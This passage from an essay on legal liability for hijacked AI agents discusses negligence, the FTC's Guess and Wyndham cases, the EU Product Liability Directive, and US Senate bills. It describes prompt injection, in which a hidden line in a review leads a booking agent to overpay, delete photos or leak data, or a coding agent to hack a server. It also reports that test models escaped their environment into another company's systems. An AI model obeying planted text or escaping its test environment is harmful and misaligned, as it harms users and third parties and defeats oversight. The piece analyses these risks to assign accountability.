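The last row of the table depends on deterrence. If the police find a placer after the theft and he repays the money, the victim is better off, but the theft still happened and someone had to pay for the investigation. The confirmation step becomes less valuable only when placers are deterred beforehand. Companies that plant text under their own names are the most likely to be deterred, which is a reason to pursue them directly and to worry less about protecting agents from them.

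The party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost also varies with the precaution. An agent maker can build a confirmation step once for all its customers and train the model to resist known attacks. A deployer knows what a normal payment looks like in its own business and can deny the agent access to the mailbox. The user is best placed to choose a spending limit, if that setting is available. Putting the whole loss on one party would weaken the others' incentive to take care, so it makes sense to hold the maker or deployer liable first and reduce the award if the user ignored a clear warning.

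### When the loss begins with a crime

An agent maker may not escape liability in American courts by blaming the criminal who planted the line. If the risk of a crime is the reason for taking a precaution, the crime doesn't excuse someone who failed to take it.

In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a tenant in Washington, D.C., was assaulted in her building's hallway. The landlord had cut back security as crime in the building rose. A federal appeals court held that the landlord had a duty to protect tenants against foreseeable crimes, partly because nobody else could secure the shared hallways. The traveller is in a similar position because she can't repair the software between the web page and her bank card. However, the law treats landlords and tenants as having a special relationship, and a court might not extend the duty to a software company.

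Herbosch likewise doubts that an intervening wrong will matter much in AI liability, because negligence that enables someone else's negligence can itself be grounds for a claim. Some scholars criticise this doctrine, and a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation more easily than carelessness does. But a maker that advertises its agent's resistance to prompt injection can't plausibly say it never expected an attack.

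The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long taken the same view of weak security. In 2003 the clothing company Guess settled FTC charges that its online shop had been open to SQL injection since at least October 2000. In February 2002 a visitor used this attack to read customers' credit card numbers, which the company had promised to store encrypted. The settlement required Guess to set up a security programme with regular outside audits.

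The hotel group Wyndham later challenged the FTC's power to bring such cases. Hackers had broken into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC said that more than $10 million in fraudulent charges followed. Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when it is itself a victim of crime. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit disagreed and let the case continue, because a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if a criminal caused it more directly.

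The comparison with Guess is imperfect because SQL injection had a cheap, reliable fix and prompt injection still has none. A settlement also sets no binding precedent, and the FTC's case rested partly on an alleged broken promise by Guess. The case is a good model for the FTC to use against an agent maker that skips known precautions or exaggerates its product's safety, but a poor one against a maker that takes every reasonable precaution and still fails.

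European law goes further. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantial update can count as a new product. The maker is liable if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether or not the maker was careless. If a faulty model makes an agent unsafe, the company that supplied the model may also be liable.

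Under the directive, when a defect and another person's act together cause damage, that person's part does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The preamble's example is someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. An agent maker therefore couldn't reduce the victim's claim by pointing to the placer, though national law may let it recover the money from him. It also couldn't exclude its liability in its terms of service. A successful attack does not by itself prove a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect an agent that nobody can fool. If the victim was careless too, a court can reduce the award.

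The directive would still do little for the traveller, because it excludes purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work, so she could claim if a hidden line made her agent delete her photographs. But if the line made the agent pay for a suite, she would have to rely on contract law or ordinary negligence law, much as an American would.

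### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would create duties that suit the traveller's case better. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large platforms would have to admit users' registered agents on the same terms as the users. In return, an agent would have to follow its user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. These duties would effectively fall on the agent's provider, which could not use its terms of service to avoid them and would have to keep auditable records. The FTC would register providers and could seek penalties for each affected user.

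Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The law firm notes that the bill does not say when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss when an agent acts without authority. Prompt injection makes that omission more serious. The traveller could argue that the agent failed to follow her instructions when it obeyed a stranger, and the provider could answer that even a prudent company can fall victim to a new trick. The bill also doesn't distinguish legitimate advertising from interference, even though sellers will have more reason to try to attract agents once platforms have to admit them. A short clause making the provider liable for unauthorised payments, unless the user approved them or ignored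 a specific warning, would settle the most common dispute.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without direct human instruction. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) say the incident raises the question of whether a company is liable under the CFAA, the federal hacking law, when an agent acts on its own. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would address this problem by making operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

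The bill has separate liability tests for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

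The bill would cover some hijacked agents. If a hidden line of text made a capable coding agent break into another company's server, that company's lawyers could ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions against such instructions. The bill would probably not cover a booking agent that overpaid, because no hacking occurred. Experts still disagree about which precautions work, so it is harsh to send someone to prison because he "should have known" something, and that part of the test would suit civil claims better.

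The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

Two further proposals concern lawsuits more generally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would end the argument over whether an agent is a product or a service. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan had proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The CLAIM Act might help the friend whose details leaked from the traveller's mailbox, since he never chose to use an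 agent and agreed to no terms.

### Objections to making agent makers pay

Agent makers can fairly say that they don't yet know how to stop every injection. Under negligence law, this is a good defence for a company that used the best available methods. It is no defence under strict liability, which also aims to spread losses that nobody could prevent at a reasonable cost. In the invented example, a maker that paid for every hijacking would owe $50,000, or five cents per payment. After adding the confirmation step, it would spend one cent per payment on the step and half a cent on the remaining losses. It could include this cost in its price, so each user would in effect be buying insurance against a rare but painful loss.

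The real figure could be much higher, since nobody knows how often working agents encounter planted instructions or what the mistakes cost. Insurers would struggle to price cover, and small companies might be unable to buy it. Strict liability could then leave the market to a few large firms. Kolt sees a related danger in holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, because rich companies might stop building specialised agents and leave them to firms with fewer resources and less safe products.

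Critics also fear that liability bills would slow useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Herbosch accepts a version of this concern when most of an agent's benefits go to people who don't pay for it. That exception fits a medical research tool much better than a booking agent, whose benefits go mainly to the traveller and the hotel. If people would stop using a booking agent once its price included the harm it causes, it was probably not worth using.

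Liability is harder to assign when the model is open. A deployer can download a model that a university released for free, add its own software and give the model access to customers' payment cards. Suing the university would discourage open research and might recover no money. The deployer, rather than the university, should be liable for the loss because it chose the model and gave it access to the cards. If a traveller runs the same model on her own computer, she is both user and deployer, and will often bear her own losses.

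If the companies were excused, the traveller would bear these losses, and her only remaining claim would be against a stranger who posted a review from a throwaway account. She is unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for someone who cost her €600. An agent maker that has reimbursed a hundred travellers for the same planted line has far more reason to look for him, and it can check its logs to see which page the agents were reading.
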